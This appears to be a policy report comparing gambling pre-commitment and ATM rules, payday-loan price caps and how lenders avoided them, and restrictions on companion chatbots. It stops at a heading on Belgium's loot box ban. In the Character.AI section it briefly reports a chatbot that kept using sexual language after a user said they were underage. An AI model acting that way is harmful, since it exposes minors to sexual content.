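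After the ATM ban, high-risk gamblers in particular spent less and played for less time. Pro Bono Australia's *ATM Ban Helps Problem Gamblers* (2013) reports that Swinburne University's evaluation, which the state government funded, drew on more than 900 interviews with players and observations at 89 venues. But the lead evaluator told Hospitality Hub that the most entrenched problem gamblers went to cash machines elsewhere or used EFTPOS. Some withdrew more in the venue than the old daily limit had allowed, and the evaluation suggested a daily limit on EFTPOS as well.

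In December 2015, Victoria introduced YourPlay, a voluntary pre-commitment system on every machine in the state. Players could get a card, set a limit on time or money, and receive a warning when they reached it, but they could then keep playing. The Premier of Victoria's *Australian First Pre-Commitment Rolled Out Statewide* (2015) cited a study in which one in three players said they would use such a system.

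*Evaluation of YourPlay* (Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues, 2019) found that hotel and club customers used YourPlay cards for only 0.01% of the money they bet in 2017/18. At 170 venues, nobody used one all year. One venue manager said the system "has been implemented successfully, but it has not been a success". The technology worked, and about a quarter of card users said it made their limits easier to keep.

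The venues were a large part of the problem. Researchers posing as customers tried to sign up on 157 visits and got a working card with the right limit on only 24. On 58 visits they got no card, and on another 31 they got one that did not work. Staff discouraged them ten times. Venues earn money from customers' losses, so they have little reason to promote a tool that helps customers stop. In earlier voluntary trials in South Australia, more people signed up when staff recommended the limits in person.

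Most gamblers may not need a limit, so low uptake isn't always a failure. Heirene and Wohl (2025) ask what share of players should be using such tools. But YourPlay can't have reached many of the people it was meant to help. A state commission estimated that Victorian gamblers lost between $1.0 billion and $1.4 billion more than they could afford in 2010–11, about two-thirds of it on machines. These machine losses were a quarter to a third of all machine spending, and YourPlay covered a ten-thousandth of the money bet.

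### From optional to compulsory cards

In December 2023, Melbourne's casino, Crown, made the YourPlay limit-setting system compulsory on its machines. Everyone must set limits on time and losses before playing, and anyone who reaches a limit is locked out for 24 hours or seven days, depending on their earlier choice, according to state minister Lily D'Ambrosio's announcement, *Keeping Patrons Safe From Gambling Harm*. More than 400,000 people registered within a year, according to Crown Resorts' *Crown Melbourne Welcomes Carded Play Throughout Victoria* (2024). In the first six months of the voluntary system, players across the whole state had activated only about 23,400 cards (Premier of Victoria, 2016).

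Registrations show that people accepted the card as a condition of playing, but not that they lost less money. Crown's former chief executive said that the casino lost about 13% of its visitors and slightly more of its business because of the change, according to The Nightly's *Crown Resorts trims annual loss to $165m amid ‘challenging conditions’*. Those losses are consistent with a real reduction in gambling, but the hospitality trade was weak that year, and gamblers could still play without a card in hotels and clubs. People also choose their own limits and can set them too high to matter, as many bet365 customers did in the trials described earlier. The state regulator, VGCCC, also found that the lockout had failed to stop 22 customers from playing on after they reached a limit.

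The system has been slow to reach hotels and clubs. Customers lost $3.15 billion on machines there in 2024/25, according to City of Greater Dandenong's *Gambling Trends and Impacts*. Parliament passed a law for compulsory cards in May 2025, according to VGCCC's *Gambling Legislation Amendment (Pre-commitment and Carded Play) Bill 2024* (2025), but the government postponed its trial at the same time. The law also lengthens each spin on new machines from 2.1 to 3 seconds, according to Senet's *Victorian Parliament passes new pre-commitment and carded play legislation*.

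The government then announced a trial at 43 venues for September to November 2025. The card would be compulsory but the loss limit optional, according to Premier of Victoria's *New Trial To Help Prevent Gambling Harm* (2025). Monash Council, in one of the three trial areas, refused to support the trial because the limit was optional, as it explained in *Media response Victorian Government pokies trial II* (2025). The objection has some support in research. The Australian Institute of Family Studies considers it critical that a system covers all gamblers and that nobody can override a limit. A compulsory card with an optional limit meets only the first condition, though it would give researchers complete records of how much each person loses.

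Other parts of Australia are moving in different directions. In January 2026, Tasmania decided to let venues have cash machines that use facial recognition and a daily withdrawal limit, while it watches how cards work elsewhere, the Tasmanian Times (2026) reported. A bill in the Australian Capital Territory, the area around Canberra, would instead ban cash machines in venues and require a verified account and a loss limit for every player, according to Tupikova (2026), in *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues*.

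### What a limit would mean for a chatbot

A maximum stake or a minimum spin time would do little for users of a companion chatbot, who mainly lose time rather than money. If someone sends one message a minute for two hours, adding four seconds to each reply would lengthen the conversation by eight minutes, or cut it by seven or eight messages if the user still stopped after two hours.

A loss limit translates better to chatbots, as a limit on time. Under a version of Crown's rule, users would choose a daily maximum before their first conversation, and the app would lock when they reached it. Norway also sets a maximum that players can't raise, which is harder to justify for chatbots. Money lost to a machine is gone, but a housebound person may reasonably want three hours of conversation. Unlike a lockout on a gambling machine, a chatbot lockout could also cut off a user in the middle of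 a crisis, so the app would need to let such conversations continue or connect the person to human help.

The rules on banknotes and cash machines suggest a milder approach. They left gambling available but interrupted it, and heavy gamblers responded at least as much as others. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be to stop it from messaging first, or to close the conversation after an hour and make the user reopen the app. Victoria's experience suggests that such settings should apply by default, because few people will look for them and a company that profits from users' attachment has little reason to promote them.

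Any of these rules would be easier to avoid than Norway's. The Norwegian server tracks a player's losses on every terminal, but a limit inside one chatbot app doesn't stop the user from opening another. A limit set on the phone could cover several apps, but only if someone decided which apps count as companions. Companies would have an incentive to stay outside that definition, as Betfred did with its cycling game. Britain's regulator could get that game withdrawn within days because bookmakers, unlike most chatbot companies, need a licence to operate.

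## Before-and-after studies of payday loan caps, and how lenders avoided them

Payday lenders in Ohio got around a price cap for about ten years, while two British bookmakers got around the £2 limit on roulette stakes for a few days. Britain had far less trouble than Ohio when it capped payday loan prices in 2015, mainly because the two laws defined the loans they covered differently.

### What repeat borrowing costs

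A typical American payday lender charges $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks. A year has about 26.1 two-week periods, so someone who renewed a $100 loan all year would pay about $391 in fees, an annual rate of 391%. Someone who borrows $100 once and repays on time pays only $15. The harm therefore depends heavily on how often people borrow again.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, obtained loan records from storefront payday lenders. Burke, Lanning and colleagues (2014), in *CFPB Data Point*, used these records to analyse more than 12 million loans in 30 states. They counted a loan as renewed if the borrower paid to extend it or took out another within 14 days of repaying it. By that measure, borrowers renewed 82% of loans.

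More than half of new borrowing sequences ended after one renewal or none, and only 15% reached ten loans. But these long sequences contained half of all loans, and the lender collects a fee on each one. At a fee of $15 per $100 borrowed, a borrower's total fees exceed the original sum with the seventh loan, and 62% of loans were in sequences of seven or more. Few borrowers reduced the debt over time. In more than 80% of sequences with a renewal, the last loan was at least as large as the first.

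Several states had tried to interrupt these sequences by making borrowers wait between loans. Florida, for example, required a 24-hour wait. States with waiting periods had far fewer same-day renewals, but their 14-day renewal rates were within three percentage points of those in other states. Borrowers who have just spent most of a pay cheque repaying a loan are probably still short of money the next day, so a waiting period that ends before their next pay cheque delays the next loan without removing the need for it.

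### Britain's price cap

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over regulation of British consumer credit in April 2014. That year it limited lenders to two renewals of a loan. It also restricted continuous payment authorities, which let a lender take money from a customer's account through a debit card. Some lenders had kept trying until money appeared, and the new rules made them stop after two failed attempts.

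Parliament had also told the regulator to cap prices. According to FCA's *High-cost short-term credit*, some lenders were charging as much as 4% a day, and a typical customer took out six loans a year. The cap, in force since 2 January 2015, has three parts:

- Interest and fees may not exceed 0.8% of the sum borrowed per day.
- Fees for missing a repayment may not exceed £15.
- Total charges may never exceed the sum borrowed.

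Someone who borrows £100 for 30 days and repays on time therefore pays at most £24 in charges, compared with £120 at 4% a day. A borrower who misses the due date may owe another £15, which brings the charges to £39. Interest can continue at 80 pence a day, and after about 76 more days the charges reach £100. The lender can then add nothing more, so the borrower never has to repay more than £200 in total.

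The total limit also restricts the daily rate on longer loans. At 0.8% a day, charges reach 100% of the loan after 125 days, so a lender offering a six-month loan has to charge less per day, as the competition regulator, the CMA, noted in its *Payday Lending Market Investigation*.

### Borrowers before and after the cap

FCA's *High-cost credit* (2017) reviewed the results after two years.

| Measure | 2013, or before the cap | 2016, or after the cap |
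|---|---|---|
| People who borrowed during the year | 1.7 million | 760,000 |
| Loans during the year | 10.3 million | 3.6 million |
| Amount lent | £2.5 billion | Just over £1 billion |
| Typical cost of a loan | Over £100 | About £60 |

The regulator estimated that 760,000 borrowers were saving a total of £150 million a year, or about £40 on each of five loans. Defaults fell considerably. Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debts, reported 60% fewer problems with these loans than in 2014. Before the cap, lenders had earned about half their revenue from interest and charges on late or unpaid loans. Respondents to the review put the share after the cap at 20–25%, so lenders had less to gain from customers who could not repay.

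The review did not try to separate the effect of the cap from that of the other new rules, and much of the fall in lending came before the cap. Lenders made 54% fewer loans in the first half of 2015 than in the first half of 2014, but only 28% fewer than in the second half of 2014. Loan numbers must therefore have fallen by about 36% between the two halves of 2014, while lenders were adjusting to the FCA's first rules and applying for licences. Fewer people were also applying for loans, possibly because lenders advertised less.

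The fall in price is easier to attribute to the cap. Between the second half of 2014 and the first half of 2015, the amount lent fell by 23% and revenue fell by 51%, so revenue per pound lent fell by more than a third just as the cap took effect.

The cap made loans cheaper, but first-time borrowers were still more likely than their credit history predicted to miss a payment or have another bad event on their credit file. This extra risk was the same just after the cap as just before it, so the FCA inferred that price was not the main cause. Borrowers could still repay one loan and take out another. One borrower in ten took out at least 12 loans in 2016, although the average per borrower fell from about six in 2013 to just under five.

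### People whom lenders turned down

A price cap makes the riskiest customers unprofitable, and opponents warned that those customers would go to loan sharks. The FCA forecast that 89% of people who could get a payday loan under its 2014 rules would still be able to get one after the cap. Its review included a survey of 1,800 current, former and rejected borrowers.

Of the people lenders had rejected, 60% did not borrow from anyone else. About 25% turned to informal sources, mostly friends and family, and 15% took out another form of commercial credit. Only 1% reported missing a bill because they didn't get the loan, and 63% thought the rejection had been for the best. These are retrospective judgements, and people may come to accept a decision they could not change, but credit records also showed little switching to other expensive loans.

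The evidence on illegal lending is weaker. Fewer than 5% of rejected applicants said they would consider an illegal lender, the same as before the cap, and the FCA found no clear sign of an increase when it spoke to enforcement teams and community groups. But people who owe money to illegal lenders are hard to find and often afraid to talk, so a survey would probably miss a small increase.

### Wonga's collapse

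In October 2014 Wonga, Britain's best-known payday lender, agreed to write off about £220 million owed by 330,000 people, after the FCA found the lender's checks on customers inadequate. Wonga kept lending under the cap, but customers continued to make claims over older loans. They could take these to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial companies. Payday loan complaints to the ombudsman more than tripled in 2016, and it upheld 59% of them, compared with 43% of all complaints.

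Wonga went into administration in August 2018 and blamed a surge in compensation claims. The cap had left it with less income to pay them, but most of the claims concerned loans it should not have made. The duty to check that customers can afford their loans was therefore a powerful sanction, but it worked badly as compensation, because Wonga's administrators paid successful claimants only 4.3% of what the company owed them.

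### American studies of access and bans

The fact that states have different laws gives American researchers something the FCA lacked, namely similar people with and without access to payday loans.

Brian Melzer's *The Real Costs of Credit Access* (2011) studied households in states that prohibited payday lending. Households near the border of a state that allowed it, who could drive across for a loan, had more difficulty paying their mortgage, rent and utility bills than similar households farther away. Scott Carrell and Jonathan Zinman's *In Harm's Way?* (2014) used the fact that the US Air Force decides where its personnel live. Airmen stationed where payday loans were available performed worse at work and were less likely to be eligible to re-enlist. The design is strong because the airmen had not chosen their location for its lenders. But young airmen have secure pay and lose their careers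 over bad debts, so the result may not apply to other borrowers.

*Payday Loan Choices and Consequences* (Bhutta, Skiba and Tobacman, 2015) compared applicants who scored just above a lender's approval cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups were nearly identical except that one got the loan, and their later credit scores barely differed. Most applicants already had very poor credit, so a loan could do little further damage to their scores. Credit files also omit the harm that Melzer measured, since they generally do not show whether someone struggled to pay the rent.

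Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff, in *Consumer Borrowing after Payday Loan Bans* (2016), found that after states banned payday loans, payday borrowing fell but people used other expensive credit more, such as pawnshop loans, and the total number of people using high-cost credit did not fall. The British review found less clear evidence of this shift, possibly because Britain left a legal, cheaper version of the same loan on the market, or because many rejected British applicants had family who would lend to them.

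In March 2021, Illinois capped almost all consumer loans from lenders other than banks at 36% a year. *Effects of Illinois' 36% Interest Rate Cap* (Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller, 2023) compared Illinois with neighbouring Missouri and found that people with poor credit got fewer loans after the cap, and larger ones on average. In the paper's survey of Illinois borrowers, 79% wanted the option of returning to their old lender. Supporters of the cap argue that the law was meant to reduce high-cost lending, and that a borrower's wish to return to a lender does not establish that the loans left that borrower better off.

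### Whether borrowers foresee the next loan

Much of the argument for a ban assumes that borrowers expect to repay in two weeks and are then trapped. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in 2019 with 1,205 customers of a large payday lender in Indiana. On average, borrowers thought they had a 70% chance of taking out another payday loan within eight weeks. Among those who got no reward for staying out of debt, 74% did.

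People who had taken out three or fewer loans from this lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while the rest predicted correctly. The less experienced borrowers have the most to learn from cost disclosure, such as Bertrand and Morse's envelopes. A panel of 103 experts had expected borrowers in general to be wrong by 30 points.

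People who expect to keep borrowing may still want to stop. The researchers offered borrowers $100 if they took out no payday loans for eight weeks, and measured how much guaranteed cash they would accept instead. The offer is equivalent to a gift of $100 combined with a $100 charge for borrowing. Suppose someone expects a 70% chance of borrowing without the offer and 50% with it. At the average of the two, 60%, the expected charge is about $60, so the offer is worth about $40. Someone who values it at more than that wants help to avoid borrowing. Participants valued the offer at about 30% more than this method predicts, even though they, like most people, disliked uncertain rewards. In a separate question, 54% said they would "very much" like extra motivation to stay out of payday debt.

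Allcott and colleagues put these results into a model in which people give extra weight to the present. Borrowers in the model value future costs at about 74 to 83% of what they would without this bias, and they are largely aware of it. They take out loans that are mostly worth having, then put off repaying for longer than they would have liked. A ban prevents the delay but also takes away the worthwhile loan, while a limit on repeat loans keeps the first loan available and forces the earlier repayment that borrowers wanted.

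However, the gains from that limit are small and depend on the model's assumptions. If borrowers' finances vary sharply from one fortnight to the next, the option to wait is valuable and even a repeat limit leaves them worse off. The model also assumes that people don't respond to a limit by starting a new run of loans later. Many states restrict renewals, but Allcott and colleagues consider most of these rules ineffective because borrowers can take out a new loan within the same pay period.

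### How lenders changed the licence and kept the price

In 2008, Ohio capped payday loans at 28% a year, and voters upheld the cap in a referendum that November. The cap limited the charge on a two-week loan of $300 to about $3.20, compared with $45 at the typical American fee. But it applied only to lenders licensed under the new Short-Term Loan Act. Payday lenders instead got licences under two older laws, on small loans and mortgage loans, and continued to make short unsecured loans.

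In one disputed loan, Rodney Scott borrowed $500 for two weeks from a lender with a mortgage licence. The lender charged $5.16 in interest, at 25% a year, plus $10 for a credit check and $30 for setting up the loan. Scott therefore owed $545.16, an annual rate of about 235%. In 2014, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the older law allowed the loan and that the 2008 act did not forbid it.

Ohio's legislature closed this loophole in 2018 by barring lenders and brokers from using other licences for small, short, expensive loans. The new law let lenders charge more than the 2008 act had, with a monthly fee on top of 28% interest, but limited total charges to 60% of the original loan, or $180 on a $300 loan. The 2008 cap was stricter but had almost no effect, because payday lenders could avoid it by using other licences.

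Texas lenders avoid the state's interest limit by using a second company. An outside lender provides the money at no more than 10% a year, or about $1.15 on $300 for two weeks. The shop registers as a credit services organization, a category originally meant for businesses that help consumers repair or obtain credit, and charges a fee for arranging and guaranteeing the loan. At a fee of $22 per $100, the customer pays $67.15 to borrow the $300, an annual rate of about 584%, but only the $1.15 counts as interest. A federal appeals court accepted this distinction in 2004. Burke and colleagues found that nearly all payday loans in Texas used this structure. The state later required shops to hold a licence and disclose their costs, but did not cap the fee.

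Other lenders avoid rate caps by using a bank's legal status. Federal law lets a bank charge customers nationwide the interest rate allowed in its home state. A payday or instalment lender can find the customers, have a bank in a permissive state issue the loan, and buy most of the loan from the bank a few days later. The lender takes most of the profit and the risk, and the bank collects a fee. Illinois anticipated this arrangement and wrote its 36% cap to treat whoever has the main financial interest in a loan as the lender, whichever name is on the contract.

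Lenders that partner with Native American tribes rely on the tribes' sovereign immunity, which generally prevents a state from suing a tribe without its consent. Some of these partnerships were largely nominal. Scott Tucker, a racing driver, ran an online payday lending business that tribes owned on paper, but the tribes received only about 1% of its revenue. A federal jury convicted Tucker in 2017, and the judge sentenced him to more than 16 years in prison.

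Companies that run pay-advance apps don't call their advances loans. They give users part of their wages before payday and collect the money when the wages arrive. Many charge no interest, but they sell faster delivery and ask for a tip. A $4 fee for faster delivery and a $2 tip on a ten-day advance of $100 amount to an annual rate of 219%. California's financial regulator calculated in 2023 that the average rate was above 330%, close to that of a payday loan. The CFPB proposed in 2024 to treat many of these advances as credit but never adopted the proposal.

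### The federal rule of 2017

A national rule issued by the CFPB in 2017 could have overridden much of this variation. It required lenders to check that borrowers could afford a payday loan, and it imposed a 30-day break after three loans in a row, long enough for almost everyone to receive at least one pay cheque. The break is close to the limit on repeat loans that Allcott's model supports.

It never took effect. Under new leadership, the bureau proposed withdrawing the affordability requirements, arguing in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Releases Notices of Proposed Rulemaking on Payday Lending* that this would increase access to credit. The bureau withdrew them and the 30-day break in 2020.

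The remaining part of the rule requires a lender to get the borrower's consent before trying again after two failed attempts in a row to take money from the borrower's account. Each failed withdrawal can cost the borrower a bank fee, so the rule limits a charge that a cap on the lender's prices would not count. The rule also applies to some "buy now, pay later" companies and to instalment lenders that charge more than 36% a year, according to NCLC's *CFPB won’t enforce Bounced Payment Rule held up by U.S. Supreme Court* (2025), a consumer advocates' press release.

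Payday lenders' trade groups delayed even this part for years with lawsuits, one of which challenged the way Congress funds the CFPB. The Supreme Court rejected that challenge in 2024, and lenders were due to comply from 30 March 2025. Two days before the deadline, the CFPB announced that it would not prioritise enforcement or supervision of the payment rules. American Banker's *CFPB will not enforce payday lending rule* called the reprieve "shockingly broad".

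In July 2026, the bureau confirmed that it planned to reconsider all that remained of the 2017 rule. National Law Review's *CFPB’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda Tees Up Long-Awaited NPRM to Reconsider Payday Lending* (2026) expected a proposal as early as that month and advised lenders to keep complying, since any change would take time and might face a legal challenge. Federal oversight of lenders has also loosened more generally. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *CFPB Adopts ‘Lighter Touch’ Bank Supervision Amid Funding Battle* (2026) reported that banks and other consumer lenders were finding it easier to pass the bureau's examinations. The British and American regulators wrote nearly the same rule about failed withdrawals, but only the British regulator has consistently supported its rule.

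### Why a cap on total cost is harder to avoid

The British cap applies to most unsecured loans that last up to a year and have an annual rate of at least 100%, whatever the lender calls its product and whichever licence it holds. A lender can avoid the cap by charging 99%, but that rate, compounded over the year as British rules require, yields only about £5.80 on £100 lent for 30 days. The cap allows £24, so on a short loan the lender earns less by avoiding the cap than by obeying it. The FCA knew of a few products priced just below 100%, mostly longer loans, and found that they had not become more common.

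Lenders also gain little from relabelling charges when the law limits all charges together. Scott's lender in Ohio kept its interest within the legal rate and added $40 in other fees. Under a combined limit, the credit check and the set-up fee would have counted towards the same limit as the interest.

In 2007, the US government also capped payday loans to military families at 36% a year, but it defined a payday loan as one of up to $2,000 lasting no more than 91 days. Lenders responded by offering slightly longer loans or credit lines. In 2015, the Department of Defense extended the cap to most kinds of consumer credit and counted more of the fees toward it.

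A total cap still has weak points. The British cap excludes overdrafts and loans whose repayments agents collect at the customer's home, and the FCA found in 2017 that unarranged overdrafts often cost considerably more than payday loans. The cap also applies to each loan separately, so someone who repays £100 plus £24 every month and immediately borrows again pays £288 in charges in a year without any single loan coming near its limit. To prevent this, regulators would also need to limit repeat loans and require a break long enough for the borrower to receive a pay cheque.

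## What happened when companion apps were restricted or changed

The nearest equivalent to Norway's slot machine ban is a companion company's decision to remove a feature or model, or to block a whole group of users. Several companies have done this since 2023, some under pressure from regulators. Researchers have mostly studied the results by reading what users posted online.

### Replika drops erotic role-play

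In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. The company tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, in every country without warning. When users tried to start it, their companions now answered "let's change the subject".

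For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika groups on Reddit in January and February 2023.

| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with phrases that suggest mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
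| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of posts that were negative rose from about 25% to 38%. It did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the change. Software had sorted the posts by emotion, and two of the researchers checked 100 that it had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the user having lost their Replika altogether.

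The posts show that some users were grieving, but not how many. According to the paper, Replika had 2.5 million active users, so about one in 660 wrote a post in the sample. The number of posts also quadrupled, probably because upset users had more reason to write, and that alone would raise the share of negative posts.

People in these groups were unusually attached to begin with. In a survey of 101 of them, users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. Another 120 users rated out of 100 how much they would mourn various losses. Replika scored 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet.

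On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February restore their earlier companion. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that made their companion cold. The mourning they expected to feel averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if the company let users restore the earlier version. Among people who imagined no change and no such option, it averaged 8. The option therefore removed only part of the mourning that users expected.

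Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, which had issued the original order, announced a €5 million fine against Luka in May 2025. The European Data Protection Board dates the decision to 10 April. The Garante found that Replika had no age checks in February 2023, although the company claimed to exclude minors, and that the checks added since were still deficient. An appeal was pending when the fine was announced. More than two years after the order, Luka had not fixed the problem that prompted it, though it had chosen to remove a feature for adults everywhere.

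### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and stopped letting users choose the old model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model permanently, and it did so on 13 February.

Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts published during nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. Of the posts that complained of losing a choice, 28% also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of other posts. They were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Some of the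 anger was therefore about how OpenAI made the change, and a company can choose how it retires a model even when it has to retire one.

Few of the posts described moving to another service. Many users believed their companion existed only in that model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag, up to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement, although OpenAI had given two weeks' notice this time. Other differences could explain the peak even if the notice helped. The second withdrawal was permanent, and the first had given users an organised movement and evidence that protest worked. The average account wrote about ten posts, so neither study is good evidence about ordinary ChatGPT users.

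The reversal may also have made the final loss harder. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) draws on about 800 Reddit posts on the end of relationships with companions. People who thought they could undo the loss often kept trying to repair the companion. One wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". People who saw the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on, and those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. These distinctions are tentative, because the paper's summary table lists repeated repair attempts as a common response to every kind of ending. They are compatible with the Replika experiment, in which users knew for certain that they could go back and did not have to hope that a company might change its mind.

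### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

In October 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and the legal pressure that followed, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It limited them to two hours a day until then. The company said it would instead offer teenagers tools for making stories and videos with its characters. It planned to identify users under 18 by combining its own age-estimation software with outside verification services.

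How well this worked is largely unknown. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes the app's age enforcement as weak because children could sign up with a false age. It also reports anecdotally that children still got in. Those observations may predate the new checks.

The evidence of how some teenagers felt is better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary but note that several users called it "absolute hell". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a young user who had relied on the app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it. Others wanted the company to block sexual content and set sensible limits without removing emotional support or creative role-play. But a company might not trust a narrower rule. In another account from the same study, a user told a chatbot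 that they were underage, and it continued to use sexual language.

No published figures show how many of these teenagers moved to other apps. Poonsiriwong's team did find users who copied chat logs and character descriptions from one service to another, including one who had moved a companion from GPT to the companion app Kindroid. To measure how many teenagers switch, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers across several apps, some of which may have weaker safeguards.

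### China's limits on playing time

China's restrictions on online gaming by minors are the largest test of a time limit on a digital product. From November 2019, China allowed minors to play for 90 minutes a day, or three hours on holidays, and banned play between 10 pm and 8 am. In 2021, it cut this to one hour, from 8 pm to 9 pm, only on Fridays, weekends and holidays, according to TechSpot.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined China's 2019 playtime rule using data from Unity, whose software many games run on. The data covered 7.04 billion hours of play on 2.4 billion Chinese accounts between August 2019 and January 2020. Heavy play meant more than four hours a day on at least six days a week, according to PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working*. After the rule took effect, an account was 1.14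 times as likely as before to show heavy play in any given week. The team had decided in advance to treat only a doubling as meaningful, so they concluded that the rule had made no practical difference.

The result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. According to The Star's *Researchers question the effectiveness of China's game time restrictions for minors* (2023), the data did not include ages, so children's and adults' accounts were mixed. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players, a rule that stopped all of them would reduce heavy play by only 20%, and a modest rise among adults could hide that. The data also end in January, when the new year holiday may have given adults more time to play.

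There were also far more accounts than people in China, and the average account recorded less than three hours of play over the whole period, so someone who split five hours a day among several games might appear as several light players. The study provides good evidence that heavy play did not collapse across this part of the market, but it can't show that children ignored the rule.

Zendle and colleagues report that their findings also held for the 2021 change. That analysis has the same problems, and testing a rule that allows minors three hours in an ordinary week requires a study that can identify them.

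A time limit for young chatbot users would be just as hard to evaluate without data on age and total screen time, so researchers should arrange access to those data before the limit takes effect.

### Thirty disruptions compared

Finding out whether one way of withdrawing a companion does less harm than another requires comparing cases. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compiles 30 changes on 19 services between February 2023 and May 2026, from shutdowns to new content filters. Companies made half of the changes for safety or to comply with outside rules, such as those of governments and app stores. In 20 cases the company gave users too little information beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version.

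For 19 of the changes, the team analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used Reddit groups about films, mental health and the Alexa voice assistant to account for wider trends. After an average disruption, the odds that software would classify a post as anxious rose by 10%. The odds for suicidal language rose by 11.5%, which would raise a share of 1% of posts to about 1.1%, but the margin of error included no change.

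Suicidal language increased more when a change removed or restricted something users relied on to sustain the relationship. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help. Lack of advance information made no detectable difference to the immediate reaction, though 19 cases are too few to rule out an effect. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before the end of an immersive AI conversation reduced feelings of loss, particularly among more attached participants.

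This is the best comparison available, but it probably overstates the typical reaction, because the team included changes that didn't completely cut off access only if there was a documented backlash. The software could also misclassify posts, since it was trained on suicidal language from a support forum, and a user who writes that a company has killed their companion may use many of the same words. Like the Replika study, this study measures what a community posts, which changes when different people start posting.

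### Bans, phase-outs and notice

When a government removes a gambling machine, players stop losing money on it. Some move to other games, as some Norwegians did, but they lose little that was good for them. Someone who loses a companion chatbot, however, may lose their main source of comfort, so a rule meant to reduce harm can also cause some.

No one knows how long that harm lasts. Do's analysis ends after two weeks, and the Replika posts cover less than a month after the change. In the trial of AI breaks described earlier, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, people who gave up AI assistants for 14 days were still less lonely than the comparison group two weeks after the break ended. But 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and all had agreed to a paid break with a fixed end. Someone whose companion disappears without warning might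 also eventually spend more time with other people, or might just be lonelier.

Opponents of a ban can cite users' distress as a harm it causes, while supporters can reply that the distress shows how dependent users had become and that waiting would make the eventual loss worse. If distress were enough to block a rule, companies could protect their products by making users more attached. The distress is a better argument for acting early and for treating existing users differently from new ones.

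Luka did something like this when it restored the old Replika only for people who had already joined. A regulator could apply a restriction to new accounts immediately and give existing adult users several months. Such a delay would be harder to justify for minors if the product has exposed them to sexual content or failed to respond when they were suicidal. Character.AI's four weeks, with a daily limit in the meantime, is closer to a justifiable delay in that case, although the company could have done more to connect distressed teenagers with human help.

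A notice period is only useful if people get a fixed date, a copy of their conversations and a chance to say goodbye, and the bot should not plead with them during it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends running the old and new models side by side for a short time, which suits a routine replacement but not a model withdrawn because it is dangerous. A company that runs out of money may be unable to keep any model running, so *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests insurance to pay for the servers, or a contractual duty to release the code.

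Companies could also test which kind of ending does the least harm. When retiring a model isn't urgent, a company could randomly assign some users two weeks' notice and others two months', offer practical help to half of each group, and survey everyone for a year. The users who still had the model after two weeks would serve as the control group that these studies lack.

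## Compliance audits of loot box bans and odds disclosure

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Character.AI keeps teenagers out of open-ended chat. Governments that ban loot boxes, or require companies to state the odds, have a similar problem, which researchers have addressed by downloading the games and checking them. These compliance audits can show whether companies obey a rule, but not whether the rule reduces harm.

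### How an audit works

Leon Xiao, a specialist in video game law, led or co-wrote all the audits below. The audits usually start with the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in a country on a given day. A tester downloads each game, plays it for up to an hour and opens the in-game shop as early as possible. A game counts as having loot boxes if the tester can spend real money on a random reward, either directly or through a currency such as gems. The tester then looks for whatever the rule requires, such as a table of odds, and takes screenshots so that others can check the classification. The compliance rate is the share of games with loot boxes that meet the requirement.

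An hour of play can miss loot boxes that a game introduces later. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, expect the method to find at least 80% of the games that have them. They also warn that popular games probably comply more often than obscure ones, because earlier audits found some popular games non-compliant and their publishers then made corrections.

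### Belgium's ban

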